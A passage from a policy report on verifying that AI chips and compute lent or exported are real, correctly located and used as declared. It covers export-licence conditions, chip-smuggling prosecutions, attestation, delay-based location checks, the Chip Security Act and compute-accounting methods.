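The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, but it chooses the sample itself. The Bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Because the testing has to happen in the United States, chips made abroad must pass through the country first. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that a 25 per cent import tariff would presumably apply to them.

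These are good conditions for an independent witness, but the laboratory's certification is narrow. The laboratory sees the chips before they leave and certifies that their technical capabilities match the application. It does not certify where they end up, who uses them or what for. The rule also requires it to confirm that the main performance figures are "at or below" the declared ones, because the government wants to keep stronger chips out of China. Someone checking a promise to supply a testing institute with compute would instead need to know that the chips are at least as fast as declared.

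The rule's requirements about later use are all in items 4 to 7, which rely on statements by the exporter, often with information from the recipient. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives reason to doubt how well this works. The US government had cleared a company called New Matrix to assemble H200 chips into servers. At the time, the company's registered address was a compound where thousands of other firms were also registered on paper. New Matrix later listed its address as an office in a Beijing industrial park. Reporters found the office empty, and the park's managers had no record of the company. A second approved assembler, Maginfra, also had a deserted office.

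An empty office shows that a complete application can leave the recipient's identity in doubt. It does not prove that anybody misused a chip, and an assembler may work somewhere other than its listed address. Pressure to approve applications quickly may have contributed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official overseeing the Bureau pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

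The November rule does more to control how chips are used. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre whose chips are already installed needs authorisation if it later begins to provide the restricted amount of computing to companies from China or other listed countries. The exporter must warn the recipient of this requirement. A licence condition that continues after delivery is closer to what a test of genuineness needs, but somebody still has to notice that the use has changed.

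### Six factors

The test below is illustrative and is not law anywhere. Four of its factors correspond to the four ways a transfer can be nominal. The other two, the recipient's independence and the results, help the verifier decide how much to believe the rest.

| Factor | Observable evidence | Who holds it | How the provider could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Serial numbers, customs papers, account records | Provider, carrier, recipient | Display dummy servers, or remove real ones after the inspection |
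| Identity | Performance tests on chips, hashes of weights, comparison of a model's answers | Provider, laboratory, recipient | Send good samples to the laboratory and other goods to the recipient; route queries to a smaller model |
| Usability | Access dates, permissions, query limits, power supply | Provider and recipient | Grant broad rights on paper and slow the account down |
| Recipient's independence | Ownership, payments, contracts, the right to publish | Company registers, banks, both parties | Set up a shell company, or pay through an intermediary |
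| Actual use | Chip-hour meters, job records, query logs | Whoever runs the machines | Run pointless jobs, or relabel commercial ones |
| Results | Test reports, faults found and fixed, users served | Recipient, its readers and its users | Commission a thin report, or reuse an old one |

An invented case shows how the factors work. A developer declares that it has lent a testing institute 1,000 H100 chips for 90 days to look for dangerous capabilities in AI models. The loan comes to 2.16 million chip-hours (1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days).

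**Delivery** is easy to confuse with sale. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping such products to China. An invoice in the institute's name would likewise show that somebody had bought or lent chips, but not that they had reached its machine room.

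**Identity** needs to be checked at the recipient's end, because a laboratory that tests chips at the factory can't rule out a swap in transit. The laboratory can give the institute the serial numbers of the chips it tested. The institute can then compare them with the serial numbers of the chips that arrive and rerun the speed test on a few chips it chooses.

The recipient is usually the best source of evidence on **usability**, because bad access disrupts its own work. If the chips arrive without the network equipment needed to connect them, the institute's engineers will know on the first day. A complaint from them is strong evidence of a problem, since the institute has reason not to annoy a supplier. If the institute depends on the developer for its next grant, the engineers may hold back complaints, so their silence is weaker evidence that the access is usable.

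This is why **independence** affects the other factors. The export rule's conditions for laboratories adapt well to recipients: no ownership in either direction and no undeclared gain from the transfer. A verifier should look up the recipient in sources the provider did not supply and visit the recipient's address. For New Matrix, a visit and a conversation at the property manager's desk revealed information missing from the paperwork.

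For **actual use**, the rule has to say whether evaluation's share is measured against the chip-hours used or the chip-hours available. Suppose the institute's meters show that it used 1 million chip-hours on evaluations and 500,000 on training a chatbot for its own website, while another 660,000 were idle. Evaluation is then 67 per cent of the hours used but only 46 per cent of the hours available. A rule that requires evaluation to be the primary purpose should use the first figure, because idle chips serve no purpose. A developer that claims credit for 2.16 million chip-hours of safety testing should be judged by the second.

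Running pointless jobs to fake use is expensive because those chips can't serve paying customers in the meantime, while relabelling commercial work as evaluation costs almost nothing. A verifier with limited time should therefore focus more on whether the job descriptions are true than on whether the chips were busy.

The verifier can compare the institute's **results** with the scale of the transfer, much as the International Court of Justice compared the output of Japan's whaling research with its catch. If the institute used a million chip-hours and published a four-page note, the verifier should ask what else it produced. Records of failed experiments and private warnings to the developer would be good answers.

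### Mandatory factors and weighed ones

The D.C. Circuit allowed EPA to require conduct if its absence would logically suggest a sham. By that standard, a legitimacy test for AI transfers should require delivery, identity, usability and actual use, since a transfer that lacks any of them is by definition a transfer in name only.

A verifier should require firms to prove each essential fact but give them some choice about which documents to use. A firm that has lost its customs form might prove delivery with the carrier's records or an on-site count. Insisting on the form would repeat the error in EPA's 2015 contamination rule.

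The actual-use requirement also needs a deadline, because the transferred compute or model won't be in use on the first day. The rule could give provisional credit on delivery and withdraw it if work hasn't begun within, say, 60 days, with an extension for delays outside both parties' control. Without a deadline, chips could earn credit indefinitely while sitting in crates, much as companies could stockpile hazardous waste they claimed they would recycle before EPA limited speculative accumulation.

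The verifier should treat results and the recipient's independence as factors to weigh, not as requirements. A genuine transfer can produce disappointing results, and a subsidiary can make full and proper use of its parent's chips. When a company moves compute between its own departments, there is no independent recipient. If the provider and recipient are not independent of each other, they count as a single source, so the verifier needs more evidence from elsewhere.

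Some independence becomes mandatory, however, if a rule exempts only transfers to a third party, as SB 53 does. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but uses the term only to add up the revenue of related companies. A regulator applying the exemption would therefore have to decide whether an affiliate can be a third party.

An honest provider can fail the test by missing just one of the four mandatory factors, and a small laboratory may do real work but keep poor records of it. The usual response is to put the burden of proof on the party claiming the exemption, since it can decide in advance what to record. That is fair only if the rule specifies beforehand which kinds of records are acceptable.

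### Combining the evidence

A verifier usually has evidence that is more common in genuine transfers than in nominal ones, but rarely has proof of any factor. The standard way to combine such evidence is to multiply odds. If a shipping record turns up in 80 per cent of genuine transfers and 20 per cent of nominal ones, it is four times as likely to appear when the transfer is genuine. A verifier who started with odds of 1 to 1 should move to 4 to 1 on seeing the record, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

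The verifier might also receive a usage log and a test report, each again four times as likely if the transfer is genuine. If the three items are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 per cent. The items are independent if, once the verifier knows whether the transfer is genuine, seeing one does not help it predict whether the others will appear. A carrier's record, a meter reading from a data centre with no stake in the deal and a report by an unconnected institute might come close to independence.

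If all three items rest on the same provider's paperwork, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A provider willing to invent the shipping record will also invent a log and a report to match, so the other two items add nothing once the verifier has seen the first.

Most real cases lie in between, but even a little organised forgery brings them close to the lower figure. Suppose one nominal provider in ten forges the whole file, and the other nine produce each item independently, at a rate that leaves each item four times likelier overall in a genuine transfer than in a nominal one. Out of 1,000 genuine transfers, 512 will have all three items. Out of 1,000 nominal ones, 100 will have all three through forgery and about one by chance. The odds are therefore 512 to 101, or about 5 to 1.

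| Evidence | Odds that the transfer is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent items | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three items from the same paperwork | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three items, with one nominal provider in ten forging the whole file | About 5 to 1 | 83% |

Asking such providers for more documents can make a complete file weaker evidence. If the verifier demands six items of the same kind, only 262 of the 1,000 genuine transfers will have a complete set, because honest parties lose documents, while all 100 forgers will still have one. The odds that a transfer with a complete file is genuine are then only 2.6 to 1, lower than when the verifier asks for a single item.

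These percentages are invented, and estimating real ones would require a record of past transfers known to be genuine or not. Starting at even odds may also be too generous when an exemption is worth a lot of money. If the verifier starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the transfer is genuine, three independent items still raise them to 16 to 1, but three items from one set of papers raise them only to even.

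The source of the evidence therefore matters more than the number of factors. A provider can fill in all six rows of the test from its own files and leave the verifier at 4 to 1, while two items of the same strength from unconnected sources give 16 to 1. The H200 application has the same weakness because its description of customer screening, list of remote users and account of physical security all depend largely on what the recipient tells the exporter. For each mandatory factor, a verifier should insist on at least one item that the provider did not produce and could not have altered.

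## Checking that the chips exist and are where they are declared to be

The best evidence on how people fake the delivery of chips comes from smuggling. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, so smugglers work hard to make it look as if the chips stayed in another country. A company that wanted credit for lending chips to a testing institute without actually lending them could copy the smugglers' methods.

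### The Supermicro-linked case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. All three had ties to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

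According to the allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the declared buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls Company-1. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts its purchases at 5% of what Supermicro earned in that period. Prosecutors say that the servers travelled through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

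As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

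The conspirators also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, in a rented warehouse where Supermicro's auditors were due to see them in August 2025. Some of the dummies were still in use that December, when the US Commerce Department came to check on the shipments. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. The Indian Express adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the visit.

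Surveillance cameras recorded the two men using the hair dryer. In its announcement, the Justice Department does not explain what first made investigators suspicious, but it cites this footage and encrypted messages in which the conspirators allegedly discussed quantities, destinations in China and ways to deceive the compliance team.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. He admitted his own part, which proves nothing against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court postponed his trial in June. It had been due to start on 2 November 2026 and is now set for March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to The Next Web's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’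 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro says that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy.

If the allegations are true, people at the seller and the buyer were working together, so the two companies' records were both false but matched, and a verifier who compared them would have found nothing wrong.

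### Shell buyers and changed labels

Other cases involve simpler disguises. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that others in the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who pretended to be buying for customers that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan.

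US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a channel for chips to reach China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and sent agents to the company with Singaporean police a month later, according to the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so they need a licence for goods under US export controls and will probably not get one. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing does not prove a crime. Singapore investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and found insufficient evidence that she had committed the suspected offences, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer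 as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### Ownership and payment records

The cheapest check is to find out who owns the recipient and where its money comes from. A small company that suddenly orders a billion dollars' worth of servers should be able to explain how it will pay for them. Prosecutors in Taiwan say that a company called Feihu could not honestly explain how it would pay for the 130 Supermicro servers it ordered in 2025. They allege that another firm bought the servers on Feihu's behalf and advanced the money so that Supermicro would not examine Feihu's funding, according to UDN's report on the trial, *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*.

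Accurate payment records can show that a company bought chips without showing where the chips are. Company-1 did pay for its servers, so its bank statements would have supported its claim that it had bought them. To find out where the chips are, a verifier needs records of things that happen only if the chips are there, such as electricity use. If a server costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers that together need more than 60 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes use. A data centre of that size has a contract with a power company, which can confirm it. But servers in storage use no electricity, so a recipient can explain a low bill by saying that it hasn't installed them yet.

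Lenders' records can be even better evidence, because a lender loses money if the collateral does not exist. *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* (Thomas) describes how Bloomberg found a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Shanghai, although the US government has never authorised their export to China. A company working at a data centre there had pledged equipment including the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and the loan papers were in Chinese regulatory filings. The company provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg could not establish how the rack had reached China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it.

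These records are scattered, and a resale can break the link between them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that companies notify the US government whenever they export, re-export or change the ownership of a controlled AI chip. A verifier could use such a register to find out who should have each chip, and so whom to ask, but not to confirm that the registered owner still has it.

### Serial numbers

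Serial numbers connect the paperwork to particular machines. Bloomberg identified the Shanghai rack by entering a serial number from the loan papers into a public warranty database, which showed that it was a GB300 system built by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A verifier can similarly check declared serial numbers against a list from the factory, and should also look for duplicates, because if two institutes report the same server, at least one of them is wrong.

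A sticker identifies only the object it is attached to, and the Supermicro-linked case shows that a hair dryer is enough to move one. Most servers and the chips inside them also store serial numbers electronically. Reading these takes longer because someone has to turn the server on, but it exposes a hollow replica, which has no stored number. An inspector who looked only at boxes would miss the relabelling alleged in the Gatekeeper case, since nobody checks Nvidia's database for a Sandkyan product.

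### Site visits

A visit can show things that documents cannot, such as whether the building has enough power and cooling, but how much it shows depends on who controls the visit. In the Supermicro-linked case, the hosts allegedly influenced the choice of auditor, managed access to the site and had time to prepare the warehouse. A verifier should therefore choose the inspector and give as little notice as possible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who says she has no legal experience, argues in relation to a US bill discussed below that a recipient who knows the date can move incriminating items out before the auditors arrive. With enough notice, a recipient can also bring in items that were missing.

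The timing of an inspection also matters. In the Taiwanese case, Nvidia and Supermicro staff visited the data centre where Feihu said it would install its servers, but they went in September 2025, before the sale, and could inspect only the room and not the machines. Prosecutors say that Feihu passed off a price quotation as a lease and that the space was too small for 130 servers. They also say that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew this but hid it from the colleagues doing the check. Allegedly, 74 of the servers left Taiwan, most of them for China via Indonesia. Customs then demanded an export permit for the other 56, and the broker's forged application exposed the scheme. The data-centre manager on trial denies the charges and compares his employer to a landlord. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employee knew of any diversion.

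Video calls are cheaper than visits but easier to stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, warns that a recipient could even use AI to fake the video feed. Any inspection shows only where the servers are on that day, and they can be moved the next day unless the inspector seals them or comes back.

### Powering on a sample

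An inspector can rarely test thousands of servers, but a fairly small random sample is enough to expose a large fraud. If 10 per cent of the servers are dummies, the chance that 30 servers drawn at random are all real is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of drawing at least one dummy.

An inspector who draws a dummy must also recognise it. A good replica may pass an inspection that consists of looking at the case and reading the sticker. If 10 per cent of the servers are dummies and a visual check recognises one dummy in ten, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and 30 draws have a 26 per cent chance. In general, the chance of catching at least one dummy is 1 − (1 − *ds*)ⁿ, where *d* is the share of dummies, *s* is the chance that the test recognises one and *n* is the number of servers tested.

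| Share of dummies | Servers tested | Chance that the test recognises a dummy | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 100% | 96% |
| 10% | 30 | 50% | 79% |
| 10% | 30 | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 60 | 10% | 45% |
| 10% | 315 | 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% | 26% |

Doubling the visual sample from 30 to 60 servers raises the chance of detection only to 45 per cent. The inspector would have to look at about 315 servers to match the chance of detection from 30 perfect tests. A test that is ten times as sensitive is therefore worth using even if it takes almost ten times as long.

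The advantage of the stronger test is greater than this, because the formula assumes that each dummy gives the inspector an independent chance of detecting it. But dummies from one workshop look alike. Suppose one inspector in ten knows which detail gives them away and the other nine never notice it. The chance of detection is then just under 10 per cent for a sample of 30, and rises only to 10 per cent if the inspector looks at every server in the building.

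Powering on the servers exposes non-working replicas, which cannot start however good they look. If prosecutors are right that the warehouse was full of dummies, turning on one or two servers chosen at random would probably have exposed the scheme. The inspector should then test the chips' speed and memory, since a working server could contain cheaper chips.

This test can be difficult in practice because a warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run an AI server, and the owner may object to opening sealed boxes. The inspector can ask for a few machines to be moved to a suitable room, provided that someone trustworthy stays with them on the way. The host must not choose which machines are tested, because a host with 50 real servers among 1,000 dummies could direct the inspector to the real ones.

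Even if all 30 sampled servers work, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in ten is a dummy. In a declared transfer of 1,000 servers, almost 100 could still be dummies. If the provider's credit depends on the exact number, the inspector needs a larger sample or a test that covers every chip.

### Attestation by the chip

Attestation could be such a test, because each chip can identify itself over a network. The manufacturer gives it a secret key, a long number that is supposed never to leave the chip, and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. The check then has three steps:

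1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.

Each challenge uses a new number, so a recipient cannot record an old response and replay it. Software can send the challenge to every chip in a declared transfer on the same morning, which removes the need for sampling and prevents one chip from being counted twice.

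Attestation does not show where the chip is. A dummy server with a working network connection could forward the verifier's number to the real chip in Shanghai and pass back a valid signature. An inspector on site can prevent this by unplugging the network cable and connecting directly to the server. A distant verifier needs another way to tell that the answer came from near the declared site.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. An ordinary computer in the declared data centre could then sign for a chip thousands of kilometres away. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in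 small-scale tests.

### Location by signal delay

The verifier can learn something about a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Delay-based systems instead use trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, or "ping", and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back.

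Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance that light covers in the measured time:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a provider declares that it has sent chips to a data centre near Singapore. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the landmark. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, so any faster reply proves that the chip is not there.

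All the ordinary errors make the chip look further away than it is. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, busy networks delay signals, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. If a bad connection makes the chip near Singapore take 25 milliseconds to answer, the limit grows to 3,750 kilometres and the verifier can no longer rule out Hong Kong. The verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply, which contains the least unnecessary delay, or use several landmarks and find the area where their circles overlap.

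For a rough estimate, a verifier can reasonably assume that the signal travelled through fibre, which narrows the circle by reducing 300 kilometres to 200. The assumption is unsafe as proof, because a radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls, and difficult to fake. It works best when the declared and forbidden places are far apart. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a couple of milliseconds of delay are enough to make a chip there indistinguishable from one in southern China. Someone who has extracted a chip's key can defeat the method anywhere by using the key in another device near the landmark.

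Pings also reach only chips that are switched on and connected. IAPS notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is where Company-1's servers were supposed to be. A smuggler can keep diverted chips offline and say that they are still in their boxes. There therefore have to be consequences if chips haven't replied by the deadline for putting them to use. For example, an inspector could visit and power on a sample of them. Even a reply from the right place doesn't show what the chip is computing.

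### Nvidia's tracking tool

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

Nvidia made the tool part of its compliance programme on 30 November 2026. Some foreign cloud providers specialising in AI will have to use it to verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

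Nvidia's tool gives a verifier useful but partial evidence. A testing institute or university that isn't an AI cloud provider may not have to use the tool, and a smuggler who never installs it won't appear in its records. Nvidia also earns money from the sales it would be checking. To avoid such a conflict of interest, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the landmarks and reporting servers. If Nvidia were the provider in a transfer, its tool's reports would count as the provider's own evidence.

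### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for verifying whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and pings, and gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

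Congress has not passed the bill yet. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The bill is flexible, so its effect depends heavily on what the Commerce Department chooses. If the department accepted scheduled audits at which inspectors only looked at the servers, a recipient could satisfy the law with the kind of display that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro-linked case. CSET still favours letting companies choose their own method during an initial testing period, after which the government could require whichever works best. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several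 times.

The bill would not require chips to have a kill switch, which could turn off a diverted chip, or any mechanism that limits where they can work, according to a passage quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate.

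### Is the technology unproven?

Industry's main objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) had already argued that the proposal was not currently viable and could do more harm than good.

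It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative US think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated delay-based location on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because a company is unlikely to ask its customers to use a tool that cannot locate chips at all.

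Cost is not a strong objection either. CSET's September 2026 comparison found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections over the long term. Each new data centre adds work for inspectors, whereas a landmark can ping additional chips at little extra expense. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. Running the landmarks, maintaining the register of intended locations and investigating suspicious results would add to that. CSET calls the total cost feasible but "non-trivial".

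It is fairer to call the system untested, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how it would perform against smugglers willing to spend money on extracting keys or keeping chips offline. CSET says the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It expects location checks to help mainly by making smuggling more expensive and by producing leads for physical inspections to follow up.

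In October 2026, Nvidia also argued that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has. But known cases set only a lower limit on diversion, and CSET says nobody knows the true volume. Random checks on exported chips would give a better estimate than known cases do.

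## Checking what the transferred compute is used for

A verifier can count and locate every chip without knowing what the chips are computing. The operator usually has good reason to withhold its code, data and weights, which are trade secrets, and its customers' messages, which are private. The verifier therefore has to learn enough about each workload to check the operator's label for it, without seeing the workload.

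According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to confirm both that declared work was what the operator says it was and that nobody did undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence. Three come from security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

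### A compute account

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how compute accounting would combine such evidence. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose that a provider lends a testing institute 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 720 hours. The invented account for the month looks like this:

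| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Declared tests | 6,120,000 | 85% |
| Idle time and repairs | 720,000 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5% |

The verifier converts the unexplained hours into operations to see how much computation they could hide. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 360,000 chip-hours come to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP (360,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14). That is about 0.5% of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The cluster would need the same number of unexplained hours every month for about 16 years to reach the threshold.

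The assumed speed is only a fifth of the H100's peak, and a cautious verifier should assume that hidden work runs at the peak. The gap would then allow 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, and reaching the threshold would take a little over three years. At either speed, the account is good evidence that nobody trained a model of that size in the unexplained hours, but weak evidence that nobody trained a smaller one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would fit into a month's gap even at the lower speed.

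The larger entry is a bigger risk. If the tests took 4 million chip-hours and the institute declared 6.12 million, it has hidden 2.12 million chip-hours, six times the visible gap, by overstating real tests. To notice this, the verifier needs to know how long the declared tests should take on those chips. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

There are four main ways to check the entries:

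| Method | What the verifier receives | What it can distinguish | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Hashes of job records, then a match or mismatch from a sealed facility | The declared job from one with different results | Prototypes for running a model; training is harder |
| Recording traffic | Hashes of everything that enters and leaves the cluster | Declared inputs and outputs from undeclared ones | A design, not yet a device |
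| Signed receipts | Statements signed by hardware | Approved code from other code; possibly the number of operations | On sale for smaller jobs, proposed for the largest |
| Classification | Measurements of power, memory use or network traffic | Training from running a model, or declared from undeclared work | Experiments on single chips and small servers; simulations of data centres |

### Re-running a sample

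The most direct check is to do some of the declared work again and compare the results. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an early version for training runs:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and logs its hash.
2. The company keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate points.
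3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the company for the transcript that explains each logged hash.
4. In a secure facility, the two sides repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript does lead to the logged weights.

If the company has no transcript that leads to a logged set of weights, it has trained something it did not declare. Shavit presented this as an unfinished design with open problems.

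Tests are easier to repeat than training, because each answer depends only on the model, the question and a few settings. The verifier can pick answers at random and generate them again.

Sampling reduces the compute needed for verification. Suppose the institute divides its declared 6.12 million chip-hours into 2,000 blocks of 3,060 chip-hours each, and 5 per cent of the blocks are false. If the verifier re-runs 60 blocks chosen at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false block. This takes about 184,000 chip-hours, or 3 per cent of the declared work, which 255 similar chips could do in a month. The blocks must be equal in chip-hours, since otherwise the institute could put all its false hours into one very large job that the sample would probably miss. The institute must also hand over the hashes of its records before it learns which blocks will be checked.

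The verifier needs to do this in a facility that both sides trust, because the operator will not send its weights to one that might leak them, and the verifier will not rely on one that the operator controls. Scher and Thiergart call such computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they are writing about rival states. A company and a testing institute in the same country could more easily agree on a third party.

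An honest re-run may also give a different answer. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can make a model choose another word. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May, reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented work on a prototype that overcomes this problem when a model is run. But the summary lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a training run used, as a direction for future research.

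A match shows that the declared job produces the declared result, but the chips could also have done other work in the meantime. Re-running therefore has to be combined with a check on the total compute used.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden job is of little use if its results cannot leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared workloads explain it.

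An operator can hide messages in ordinary traffic, such as in the exact timing of data packets or in technical fields that nobody normally reads. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each random number, so neither can use it to send a message. The operator worries that the device will leak its secrets, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an exact copy of everything the verifier receives, which lets it confirm that only hashes are leaving. With this design, neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.

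Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They intend the design to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. They assume that guards or cameras will stop any traffic from bypassing the gateway, and that the operator will store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires.

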